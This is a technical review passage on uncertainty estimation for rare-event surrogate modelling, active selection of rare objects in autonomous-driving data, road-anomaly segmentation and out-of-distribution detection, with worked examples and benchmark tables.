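When the margin falls steadily toward failure, the trend is visible in the stable runs, and the $U$ score places the next simulation further along it. But if the margin drops only within a small region, stable runs outside that region contain no sign of the drop. A Gaussian process fitted to those runs treats the margin as nearly constant, so its predicted uncertainty is low everywhere, including where failure occurs. Chang and Sapsis's first test problem is of this second type, with a narrow peak where there are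 no training data. Their experiments compare ways of training a model on fixed data, so they did not test how an active learner would search.

Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, report a case in which the $U$ score failed. The simulation computes diffusion through a material whose properties vary at random, described by 100 inputs, and the true failure probability is about 14 in 100,000. They ran AK-MCS with 220 initial simulations. Every candidate already had a $U$ score of at least 2, so the loop stopped at once. The surrogate predicted no failures, so the estimated probability was zero.

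A surrogate that had learned nothing could produce exactly this result. If the outputs follow a bell curve, a failure probability of 14 in 100,000 puts the threshold about 3.6 standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian process that had captured only the overall mean and spread would predict the mean for every candidate and give each a score of 3.6. It would satisfy the stopping rule for any event rarer than 2.3%, regardless of the simulation results. This may have happened here, since 220 points give little information about a space with 100 dimensions.

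The $U$ score can therefore work without a failure in the training data if ordinary runs show the output approaching the threshold and there are enough of them for the surrogate to learn the trend. Liu and colleagues' faults evidently met both conditions, and Pickering and colleagues' finding probably depends on similar features of their systems. Chang and Sapsis's objection holds for isolated extremes and for surrogates with too little data. An engineer cannot tell from a surrogate's confidence alone whether the system is safe or has an isolated extreme that the simulations missed.

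### Supplying the tail from outside

Chang and Sapsis's remedy is to give the model information about extremes that the labelled data lack. They call it η-learning, with "eta" standing for "extreme event aware". The user supplies a reference distribution for one number that measures how extreme an outcome is, such as the heaviest rainfall anywhere on a map. Training then minimises

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y(x_i)-y_i\big)^2}_{\text{fit to the data}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_{\tau}^{1}\big|\hat Q(q)-Q_0(q)\big|\,dq}_{\text{fit to the supplied tail}}.$$

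$\hat Q(q)$ is the value that a fraction $q$ of the model's outputs fall below, and $Q_0(q)$ is the same quantity for the reference distribution. $\tau$ is usually 0.95 or 0.975, so only the top few per cent of outcomes enter the second term. $\lambda$ sets that term's weight.

Suppose the reference distribution puts 1% of days above 100 millimetres of rain, but the model's wettest 1% of days start at 60 millimetres. The second term then adds a penalty of 40 at $q = 0.99$. To compute this penalty, the program runs the model on many unlabelled inputs and sorts the outputs. Training raises the model's predictions for the days it already ranks highest, while the first term keeps predictions for ordinary days close to the measured values. Chang and Sapsis first train on the labelled data alone, because an untrained model would rank the days almost arbitrarily.

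One test of η-learning used rainfall in the United States, with a model that turns coarse maps into detailed ones. The model trained on half a year of paired maps and was then applied to 25 years of coarse maps. Ordinary training missed the extreme rainfall completely, while η-learning closely matched the tail of the true distribution. However, η-learning increased the typical error at individual points on the map by 8%.

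The close match shows only that training can make a model reproduce a known tail, because the reference distribution came from the true 25-year record. In a further test, Chang and Sapsis deliberately supplied a heavier tail, and the model produced correspondingly heavier rain. They acknowledge that errors in the reference distribution pass directly into the results.

The method also doesn't determine where the extremes occur. Chang and Sapsis trained 20 networks on the problem with the narrow peak, changing only the starting weights, and the networks put the peak in very different places. The positions had a standard deviation of 4.0, while the true peak was only 2.9 from the centre of the map. In the rainfall test, the model sometimes predicted an extreme on a day that had none.

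The reference distribution can come from theory, such as approximations for ocean waves, or from standard families of distributions for sea levels and earthquakes. It can also come from records that contain the outcomes but not the matching inputs. A new power grid may have no such source. Anyone who could supply the distribution of its stability margin would already have the probability of instability, which Liu and colleagues set out to estimate. η-learning is therefore more useful for generating plausible extreme scenarios than for estimating how likely they are.

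It could still help an active learner that has no extreme event to start from. Chang and Sapsis propose training several η-models and running new simulations where the models predict extremes, to test which of them are real. They did not try this. In the example with 20 networks, the learner would have 20 places to check instead of searching blindly, but the real peak may not be near any of them.

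### A hundred uncertain inputs

A Gaussian process is harder to train when it has more inputs, and Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026) note in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* that its uncertainty can also be difficult to calibrate. Many simulations respond mainly to a few combinations of inputs, such as the total load on a beam, so their method looks for these combinations. It fits a Gaussian process to all the inputs, finds the directions in which the predictions change most, rotates the coordinates to line up with them, and fits again. Repeating this needs no further simulations, but a poor first fit can bias all the later ones.

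A different approach is importance sampling, which draws conditions from a proposal distribution $q$ that produces failures more often than the real distribution $p$. To correct for this, each failure counts with the weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

If failures make up 1 in 100,000 real conditions but half of the samples drawn from the proposal distribution, the sampled failures have an average weight of 1/50,000. *Metamodel-based importance sampling for structural reliability analysis* (2011) combined importance sampling with kriging (Gaussian process regression) and reported that the method was efficient with up to 100 random variables, so a large number of inputs doesn't rule out Gaussian processes.

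Gao and Karniadakis use a neural network as the surrogate and move the proposal towards failure in stages. They first train the network on 512 random simulations. In each stage, they draw 10,000 candidates from the current proposal and simulate 70 of them, choosing candidates that have predictions near the threshold and that differ from one another and from earlier training points in the network's internal features. They then update the network and shift the proposal towards conditions that the network predicts are closer to failing. The selection rule resembles the $U$ score but uses a preference for variety in place of the standard deviation, so the method needs no uncertainty estimate.

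The table compares it with importance sampling that runs the simulator every time, and with a version that picks new simulations at random. Each problem has 100 inputs, and the figures are failures per 100,000.

| Problem | Reference value | Simulator every time | Selected runs | Random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 13.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 |
| Heat equation with a random source | 5.93 | 6.00 | 5.86 | 2.2 |
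| Heat conduction in a plate | 7.63 | 7.67 | 7.57 | 4.39 |

Selection clearly mattered, since the random version underestimated the probability by 22% to 63%. The method also worked on the diffusion problem, even though its initial simulations probably included no failures (512 random simulations have only a 7% chance of including one). Moving the proposal in stages made this possible, but it relies on the same kind of trend as the $U$ score, because each stage has to use the previous stage's results to identify which conditions are closer to failing.

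A single estimate in Gao and Karniadakis's experiments requires about 720 simulations, about six times fewer than the 4,100 to 4,200 needed when the simulator runs every time. They report about 220 simulations per estimate, a reduction of about 19 times, because they repeated each experiment 50 times with the same initial network and divided its 512 simulations among the repeats. Someone who needs only one estimate has to run all 512. The AK-MCS run that returned zero had only 220 simulations in total, so the comparison was unequal.

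The 50 repeats shared the same initial network, which also affects the reported reliability. Their estimates varied by 4% to 11%, depending on the problem, but this doesn't include the effect of drawing a different set of 512 initial simulations. That effect could be larger if an unlucky set causes the network to predict failures in the wrong places.

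## Finding rare road users in driving data

A company with a fleet of test cars has probably recorded many rare cases already, but it has to find them in a vast archive of unlabelled frames. The most laborious labels to produce are three-dimensional boxes, which mark the position, size and direction of each car, cyclist or pedestrian. A detector learns to predict these boxes from camera images or from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points.

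### Uncertain, difficult and rare

An object is uncertain if the model's predictions about it are unreliable, which can happen because the object is difficult or because it is rare. An object is difficult if the sensor captured too little of it to determine its bounding box. A distant, half-hidden car is difficult in this sense, even though cars are common. An object is rare if the training data contain few others like it, as with a truck that has an unusual superstructure, even if the truck is ten metres ahead and easy to label. Labelling more data mainly helps with rare objects.

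Figures for nuScenes, a public driving data set, show how far rarity and difficulty can diverge (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026, *GA-EIRFS*).

| Class | Labelled objects | LiDAR points per object |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 339,949 | 98 |
| Pedestrian | 161,928 | 12 |
| Trailer | 19,202 | 240 |
| Bicycle | 8,185 | 17 |

Pedestrians are common but return few points, trailers are rare but return many, and bicycles are both rare and hard to see. Across all ten classes, the rank correlation between rarity and a score for geometric difficulty was only 0.16. Ten classes are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the table shows that neither property can be used as a substitute for the other.

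### Rare example mining

Counting labels finds rare classes but not rare members of a common class, because a flatbed trailer may carry the same label, "vehicle", as an ordinary car. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, a 2022 study from the self-driving company Waymo, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues tried two ways of finding these rare objects without labels.

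The first estimates how densely the data cover the region around an object. A detector trained on the labelled recordings runs over all the recordings. For each box it predicts, the program takes the network's internal features inside the box and compresses them into a vector $x$. It then trains a normalising flow on these vectors. The flow maps $x$ to a point $z$ in a bell-curve distribution, which gives the density

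$$\log p(x) = \log p(z) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. The rareness score is $-\log p(x)$, so a vehicle in a region a thousand times less dense scores 6.9 higher. Earlier flows that worked on raw pixels had failed to detect unfamiliar images, and Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by using the detector's features. The rarest objects in their labelled data included oversized trucks, a loading ramp and a few boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly.

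The second method uses an ensemble of five detectors. Each gives an object a detection score $s_j$, or zero if it misses the object, and the variance of the five scores measures their disagreement. If three detectors give a faint car 70 metres away a score of 0.6 and two miss it, the variance is 0.086. An odd trailer 20 metres away could produce the same five scores. Disagreement is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, but it can also be high for faint objects, because every detector is close to missing them and small differences between the detectors have large effects. Jiang and colleagues therefore set the variance to zero unless the object has more than 200 LiDAR points and lies within 50 metres. This would exclude the distant car but keep the trailer.

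The experiment used 10% of the training recordings in the Waymo Open Dataset as labelled data and hid the labels of the rest. Each method then chose 1,268 tracks, about 3% of those with hidden labels. A track is one object followed through a recording, and labelling tools are built to label whole tracks. Vehicles more than 7 metres long served as a known rare group.

| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles |
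|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 13.7% |
| Ensemble disagreement, difficult objects removed | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, difficult objects removed | 31.9% |

Choosing tracks by disagreement turned up large vehicles five times as often as choosing at random, and two simple thresholds nearly doubled that share. Researchers score detectors by average precision, which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. On all vehicles together, however, detectors trained on tracks chosen by disagreement scored about 87 out of 100, the same as with random choice, while the filtered ensemble and the density method gave 88 to 89. Jiang and colleagues also used the hidden labels to choose tracks by the detector's actual errors, but this favoured difficult objects and did not help.

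The gain was much larger for large vehicles. A detector trained on the labelled 10%, with automatic labels for the rest, scored 43.6 on them, compared with 60.2 for one trained entirely on human labels. Adding human labels for the selected 3% raised the score by 31%, to about 57, and adding them for 6% was enough to match the fully labelled model. That increase reflects both the selection and the additional labels. A separate test compared the method with random selection, but the random version used weaker automatic labels than the best version of the new method.

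Both methods can score only objects that a detector has found, so they miss vehicles too unusual for the detector to find. The filter also suits vehicles better than small road users. With nuScenes's sensor, a threshold of 200 points would discard nearly every bicycle.

### Distance, ambiguity and language

Later studies confirm, with an important exception, that selecting by uncertainty tends to favour distant objects. The problem is worst for detectors that use a single camera, because a large car far away can look like a small one nearby. *IDEAL-M3D* (Meier, Günther and colleagues, 2025) compared rules that choose whole images with rules that choose single objects. The scores are average precision over the whole labelling budget, which is counted in objects, and the two data sets use different standards for a correct box.

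| What is chosen | Rule | KITTI, cars | Waymo, vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Random | 12.97 | 8.07 |
| Whole images | Lowest confidence | 14.20 | 8.03 |
| Whole images | Ensemble disagreement on depth | 13.00 | 7.68 |
| Single objects | Random | 13.53 | 8.19 |
| Single objects | Lowest confidence | 8.93 | 8.06 |
| Single objects | Ensemble disagreement on depth | 9.07 | 8.79 |
| Single objects | IDEAL-M3D | 16.18 | 9.02 |

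On KITTI, a German driving data set, choosing single objects by low confidence did far worse than random choice, although choosing whole images by the same rule did better. Meier and colleagues explain this by the rule's bias towards distant objects. When someone labels a whole image, the nearby cars in it get labels too, which hides the rule's poor choices. On Waymo's data, choosing by disagreement beat random choice once it was used to select single objects rather than whole images. Meier and colleagues suspect this is because Waymo's images are video frames 0.3 seconds apart, so labelling whole images means labelling the same objects repeatedly.

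Their own method uses an ensemble to select varied objects rather than to measure disagreement. It compares objects using features from three different detectors and a general image encoder, and picks the one farthest from any labelled object. On KITTI, training on 60% of the labels, selected this way, matched training on all of them. They acknowledge that the method may still select too few examples of extremely rare classes.

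In *HeAL3D*, Rivera, Prabhakaran and Lienkamp (2025) used an approach closer to Jiang and colleagues' filter, including distance and number of points in the uncertainty score. They report that training on 24% of the samples matched full supervision on KITTI.

Some objects are so ambiguous that even people can't label them reliably. In *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied fixed roadside cameras, where annotators often need a second view from a passing vehicle to place the box around a distant object. They had people sort images into learnable and ambiguous groups, then trained detectors on each group with the same budget and class balance. Training on the ambiguous images gave worse results for cars and pedestrians and similar results for cyclists, even though both groups had the data set's original, cross-checked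 labels. Their selection method therefore first favors images with low entropy in the predicted depth, the opposite of the highest-entropy rule, and then balances classes and varies the layout. The method did better than rules based on uncertainty, but favoring confident depth predictions could also exclude rare objects whose depth the network has not yet learned.

Ahmed and colleagues appear to contradict all this, since they give extra weight to classes that are difficult to see. But they change only how often training repeats frames that people have already labelled. Each class gets the weight

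$$r_c = e^{2q_c(1+G_c)},$$

where $q_c$ is high for rare classes and $G_c$ is the difficulty score, from 0 to 1. Because the two multiply, difficulty raises the weight of bicycles from 2.58 to 5.61 but that of cars only from 1.29 to 1.49. Over four pairs of training runs on nuScenes, average precision rose by 0.9 points, and in one of them the score for bicycles rose from 30.6 to 35.9. The improvement in a class followed its increase in weight (rank correlation 0.70) more closely than its difficulty alone (0.32). On KITTI, cyclists gained in two runs and lost more in a third. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that 734 labelled cyclists are too few to repeat so often.

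Another approach is to describe the wanted object in words, which needs no uncertainty estimate. In *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection*, Tsujimoto (2025) cut detected objects out of camera images, kept the statistical outliers, captioned them with a vision-language model, and matched the captions to named classes. Tsujimoto compared a random training set with one of equal size that was half random and half chosen for bicycles and motorcycles. The second set raised average precision from 7.5 to 11.2 for bicycles and from 31.1 to 34.6 for motorcycles. Choosing rare objects without naming a class gave 7.8 and 31.2. The study did not test uncertainty-based selection.

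Searching by description is still unreliable for very rare things. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators went through 423,798 driving images and marked 90 rare classes, such as wheelchairs, loose animals and people on crutches. The best untrained text search reached a mean average precision of 14.27%, where 100% means every relevant image ranks ahead of every irrelevant one. Typical mistakes were returning ambulances for medical staff and dirty windscreens for fog.

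Rarity may also be the wrong target if the rare object doesn't affect how the car drives. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses a language model to rate recorded clips from 1 to 10, and a clip with an unusual object scores high only if the object makes the car brake, swerve or otherwise change its behaviour. Like text search, this method depends on what the language model can recognise.

### Unknown obstacles, pixel by pixel

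Semantic segmentation networks assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road, car or vegetation. If a sofa is lying on the road and the network has no class for it, the network still has to give the sofa's pixels one of the known classes. The network's uncertainty can reveal this mistake. A program can compute the entropy of the class probabilities at every pixel, mark the pixels where it exceeds a threshold, and join neighbouring marked pixels into a suspected obstacle.

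An ordinary network may well misclassify the sofa with high confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification and Resource-Demanding Computer Vision Applications of Deep Learning* (Burghoff, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes training the network on additional images of objects outside its classes and rewarding high entropy on them. A second, much simpler model then uses measurements of each flagged region to discard likely false alarms. Together, the two steps cut false alarms by 66% and overlooked objects by 50%, while accuracy on known classes fell by at most about 1%. However, because the network learns from examples, it may still confidently misclassify an obstacle unlike any of them.

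These systems still rely mainly on uncertainty. *LARAD* (2026) lists overconfidence as a continuing weakness, along with scattered false alarms from methods that judge pixels by local texture. Newer methods judge whole regions. One such method, described in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), flags a region only if it fits none of the known classes. The paper's own method adds information from a vision-language model to suppress false alarms.

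Flagging an obstacle can make the car drive more carefully, but it doesn't train the network to recognize the object. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), the RoadAnomaly test set puts animals, unknown vehicles and everything else unusual into one category. Burghoff and colleagues propose using a program to collect the flagged objects from many drives, group those with similar features, and count how often each group occurs, though they had not yet done this. If a group contained 300 electric scooters, a person could label them all at once, and the scooters could become a new class for training. The person could also discard a group of 300 shadows all at once.

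### Images or boxes

Burghoff and colleagues report that their selection rules for object detection beat random choice for the same number of labelled images, but not consistently for the same number of labelled boxes. Selection rules often score an image by adding up the uncertainties of its objects. An image of ten parked cars with an uncertainty of 0.2 each then outranks an image of one strange animal with an uncertainty of 1, and the annotator has to draw ten boxes instead of one.

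An invented example shows how this can reverse the result. The last row uses prices of 0.12 per frame and 0.04 per box, which *Exploring Diversity-based Active Learning for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) takes from US market rates.

| To reach the same accuracy | Random choice | Selection by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,000 | 500 |
| Boxes per image | 5 | 15 |
| Boxes | 5,000 | 7,500 |
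| Total price | 320 | 360 |

Selection halves the number of images but needs 50% more boxes and costs 12.5% more overall.

The same thing happens with everyday photographs. *Influence Selection for Active Learning* (2021) found that all the existing methods it tested did worse than random choice per box, and concluded that their reported gains came mainly from choosing images with more boxes. Its own method, however, needed 16% fewer boxes than random choice. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) reports that leading methods that choose whole images did not beat random choice per box with one of its two detectors. But Meier and colleagues' result for whole KITTI images shows that choosing by uncertainty can also beat random choice per box.

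Scores can correct for how crowded an image is. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) rates driving images by how rare their contents are and lowers the score of those that merely contain many common objects. Choosing single objects to label avoids the extra boxes, but it leaves the other objects in the image unlabelled, and a detector trained on that image would learn to treat them as background. Meier and colleagues exclude the areas around these unlabelled objects from part of the training signal, while Jiang and colleagues label them automatically.

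Charging by the box doesn't always put active selection at a disadvantage. In the study that supplied the prices, random selection became a strong competitor when the vendor charged only by the frame. The number of boxes also doesn't measure all the work of finding rare objects. Embacher and colleagues' annotators had to search every image, even if it contained nothing to label, and spent more than a minute on each on average, or over 7,000 hours in total.

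## Flagging unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs from sources that a model's training data did not cover, such as photographs from a hospital's new retinal camera. It scores every input and flags those that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms on familiar ones.

Researchers usually summarise a detector's quality by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Gal and colleagues also used for skin lesions. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs flagged against the share of familiar inputs flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Suppose two unfamiliar photographs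 score 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The unfamiliar photograph scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

### Four scores and how they fail

The simplest detector flags an input when the **highest class probability** in the classifier's output is low. This measures how unsure the classifier is about which of its known labels to assign. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can flag familiar inputs and miss unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so the classifier is rightly unsure about them. The AUROC for telling these from photographs of classes outside ImageNet was only about 0.6. The classifier was also no more uncertain about pictures of striped textures, which were unfamiliar to it, than about familiar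 data. In the paper's tests of 14 networks with this score and three similar ones, a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

**Ensemble disagreement** measures epistemic uncertainty, so it discounts inputs that are only ambiguous. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited training data, the plausible models would converge and stop disagreeing, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. In their test, a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew and its posterior narrowed. However, the test used a Laplace approximation for the last layer only, not an ensemble. Young's formula for linear ensembles suggests that disagreement can last longer in networks with many parameters, because more data from the same source do not reduce it in directions those data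 never cover.

A third score is the **distance in feature space** between an input and the training data. The program records the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features around those averages. With $e(x)$ for the features of a new input, the usual score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$s(x) = \min_c\, (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

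The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ converts each difference into units of the normal variation in that direction. The score fails when the network has not learned features that distinguish the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the AUROC was 0.537.

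Even when the network has learned a useful feature, the other features can mask it. Suppose a network has 512 independent features that follow bell curves, and foreign images differ from familiar ones by four standard deviations in one of them. That feature alone would give an AUROC of 0.995. But the full distance sums over all 512 features. The difference adds an average of 16 to a sum that averages 512 for familiar images, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the AUROC falls to about 0.64. Li and colleagues found the same effect in real networks. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, choosing them required examples of the foreign images, and the directions that helped with one foreign set made detection worse on others.

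The **estimated input density** measures how concentrated the training data are around a point. It comes from a generative model, such as a normalising flow, trained on the inputs without their labels. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found that such models can assign higher likelihood to images from a different source than to images from the source they were trained on. Li and colleagues cite this work along with two similar studies.

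This can happen even with a perfect density model, because an input can have high density without being typical. Suppose the training images are pure noise, each with 3,072 numbers drawn independently from a bell curve around mid-grey. The density is highest where every number equals the average, which is a plain grey image. A typical training image has a log density about 1,536 nats lower, so the model would assign the grey image a far higher density than anything it was trained on. Yet the noise would practically never produce a plain grey image, because the region around it is so small that it holds almost none of the probability. Real photographs are not noise, and other causes contribute to the failures of actual models.

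### The best possible detector

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, which Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) published in July, asks what the ideal score would be if one knew everything. Let $p_{\text{id}}(x)$ be the density of familiar inputs and $p_{\text{ood}}(x)$ the density of unfamiliar ones. The ideal score is their ratio:

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ood}}(x)}{p_{\text{id}}(x)}.$$

This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. Let $C^*(x)$ be 1 where the ratio exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and 0 elsewhere, with $\tau$ chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals the permitted level. Let $C$ be any other detector that keeps within that level. Then

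$$\int \big(C^*(x)-C(x)\big)\big(p_{\text{ood}}(x)-\tau\, p_{\text{id}}(x)\big)\,dx \;\ge\; 0,$$

because the two factors never have opposite signs. Where the second is positive, $C^*$ is 1 and $C$ can't be larger. Where it is negative, $C^*$ is 0 and $C$ can't be smaller. Multiplying out shows that the detection rate of $C^*$ exceeds that of $C$ by at least $\tau$ times the difference in their false-alarm rates, and that difference is zero or more. So no detector catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms.

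An invented example from an eye clinic shows how the ratio works:

| Kind of photograph | Share of familiar inputs | Share of unfamiliar inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, normal colours | 93% | 10% | 0.11 |
| Dust on the lens | 2% | 0.5% | 0.25 |
| Green tint | 5% | 89.5% | 17.9 |

If the clinic tolerates 5% false alarms, it should flag every photograph with a green tint, which catches 89.5% of the unfamiliar ones. A detector based on the density of familiar inputs would flag the dusty photographs first, because they are the rarest among familiar photographs. It could then flag only three fifths of the tinted ones before reaching the 5% limit, and would catch 54% of the unfamiliar photographs.

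The table doesn't include the diagnosis or the harm from a wrong one, so the best detector for these photographs would be the same if the network estimated the patient's age instead. But a classifier's uncertainty depends on which labels it has learned to predict. In practice, the second column of shares is hard to fill in, because a clinic seldom knows what its unfamiliar photographs will look like.

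Even an exact estimate of the density of familiar inputs can't replace the ratio. Li and colleagues give an example with one-dimensional inputs $x$, in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of the same width, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. The ratio rises with $x$, so the best detector flags the largest values and has an AUROC of 0.92. The exact density model also flags very negative values, nearly all of which are familiar, and reaches only 0.86. A badly wrong density model centred far to the left ranks the inputs by $x$ and so matches the best detector. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect with features from a trained network, where deliberately making a density model fit the familiar images less well improved its detection of unfamiliar ones.

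### Fourteen methods on several tasks

Researchers often use out-of-distribution detection to test whether a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well. Paplhám and colleagues checked whether methods that do well on this test also do well on others. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess error, or regret, which is a model's expected loss on an input minus the loss of the best possible prediction. Under log loss, this is the epistemic error that Khorasani and colleagues computed for artificial images. For real photographs, Paplhám and colleagues estimated the true class probabilities from repeated human labels.

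Their main data set, CIFAR-10H, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 test images. They also used eight data sets from a collection called DCIC, with subjects such as plankton and tree species, and a set of faces called APPA-REAL, for which several people guessed each person's age. On these they compared fourteen methods in four tasks:

- **Detection** separates familiar images from foreign ones. For CIFAR-10H, the "near" foreign images came from CIFAR-100, and the "far" ones were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.
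- **Active learning** started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, added the 1,000 with the highest epistemic uncertainty in each of nine rounds, and retrained the network each time. The score is the average test accuracy over the rounds.
- **Selective prediction** withholds predictions on the inputs with the highest uncertainty, to keep the error on the rest low.
- **The excess-error task** also withholds predictions, but counts only the error that a better model could have avoided.

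Selective prediction and the excess-error task can rank the same two images differently, even if neither image is foreign. On the first image, people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the network also gives each 50%. The expected loss is 0.69 nats, none of it avoidable. On the second, everyone says "cat" but the network gives "cat" only 55%. The expected loss is 0.60 nats, all of it avoidable. Selective prediction should therefore drop the first image before the second, and the excess-error task should do the reverse.

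The table gives the ranks of eight of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H. The other six were Monte Carlo dropout with a higher dropout rate, a variant that drops connections, a last-layer Laplace approximation, two ensembles whose members share weights, and another network that predicts a distribution over class probabilities.

| Method | Source of the epistemic estimate | Near detection | Far detection | Active learning | Excess error, log loss |
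|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | disagreement of five networks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| DDU | density of the network's features | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 |
| Evidential network | predicted distribution over class probabilities | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 10% | repeated passes | 8 | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Variational Bayesian network | sampled weights | 9 | 13 | 14 | 4 |
| SWAG | weights sampled around the end of training | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
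| SNGP | Gaussian process on network features | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| NatPN | predicted distribution scaled by a density | 14 | 14 | 11 | 14 |

DDU was the best at detecting far out-of-distribution images, with an AUROC of 0.935, but came next to last in active learning. SWAG was near the bottom in detection but second at ranking images by excess error. NatPN's AUROC on far out-of-distribution images was 0.219, so it usually rated them as more familiar than real test images.

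Every method retrained its own kind of network, so the active-learning ranking partly reflects how well each network trains on few labels. The variational network averaged about 62% accuracy whichever of its uncertainty estimates was used to choose the images, so its last place is weak evidence that those estimates select images badly. Selection did affect DDU's position, because its average accuracy was 67.3% when images were chosen by feature density, while the same kind of network averaged 73.3% when they were chosen by aleatoric uncertainty. Low density identifies unusual images, and as BALD's results in large pools showed, labels for unusual images may do little to help a network classify the rest.

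Paplhám and colleagues measured how closely the rankings of all fourteen methods agreed between two tasks. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Where a cell has two figures, they are for near and far detection.

| Tasks compared | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near and far detection | 0.92 | – | 0.74 |
| Excess error and selective prediction | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
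| Excess error and detection | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.64 / 0.47 |
| Excess error and active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Detection and active learning | 0.34 / 0.35 | −0.21 | 0.21 / 0.31 |

Random variation in training does not explain the low correlations, since repeating a task on CIFAR-10H with new starting weights gave rankings that correlated at 0.82 to 0.99. But there are only fourteen methods, and if we treat them as a sample from a larger population, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.65. The evidence that particular methods change rank between tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that the tasks are unrelated.

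The ranking for excess error also depends on the loss. The evidential network ranked first under log loss but thirteenth under the Brier loss, which squares the differences between the predicted and true probabilities. When only the choice of class counted, DDU, the best detector of far inputs, was also the best at finding avoidable mistakes. These rankings measure only how well each method orders its own errors. When the size of the errors also counted, the evidential network had the largest excess error of the fourteen methods.

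Selective prediction agreed with the excess-error task because the images with the highest total error were mostly those with the highest avoidable error. The agreement can break down when a network learns from everyone's labels instead of one label per image, since more of its remaining error is then unavoidable. On one set of tree photographs, the correlation fell to 0.25. Someone who wants to limit both kinds of error should rank inputs by a weighted sum of the true aleatoric uncertainty $A$ and the true excess error $E$:

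$$(1-\lambda)A + \lambda E, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Paplhám and colleagues prove that this family contains the best rule for every combination of limits. On most data sets, however, combining a method's two estimates brought it only 3–9% closer to the optimum than using the better one alone, so current methods gain little from estimating the two separately.

Paplhám and colleagues tested Khorasani and colleagues' rule of choosing images by their true epistemic error on real images with repeated labels, and it did less well than it had on artificial images. On DCIC, choosing by true excess error was typically slightly worse than random choice, and 4% worse when each image came with a single label. On the face images, it reduced the average test error by 3–8% compared with random choice. In both collections, choosing by ordinary scores, such as the entropy of the same network's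 output, generally worked better, so choosing by the true error is not an upper limit on what active learning can achieve.

All of this treats human votes as the truth, but people can make the same mistake. Paplhám and colleagues also used only one network design per data set. They advise naming the decision an uncertainty estimate should support and testing the estimate on that decision.

### Whether a classifier can notice what it never learned

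Li and colleagues go further, arguing that a better score will not make a supervised classifier reliable at detecting unfamiliar inputs, because training does not require it to learn what distinguishes its own classes from everything else. For example, a network trained only to separate trucks from cars may not represent the difference between a truck and a dog, even though they look nothing alike.

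To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, they trained a simple linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images, using a network's features and the correct labels for both groups. They took its remaining error as an estimate of the error that no detector could remove. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this error was over 5% on unfamiliar classes that resemble ImageNet's. Existing detectors did much worse than the linear classifier. A more flexible classifier might do better with the same features, so the true minimum error could be lower.

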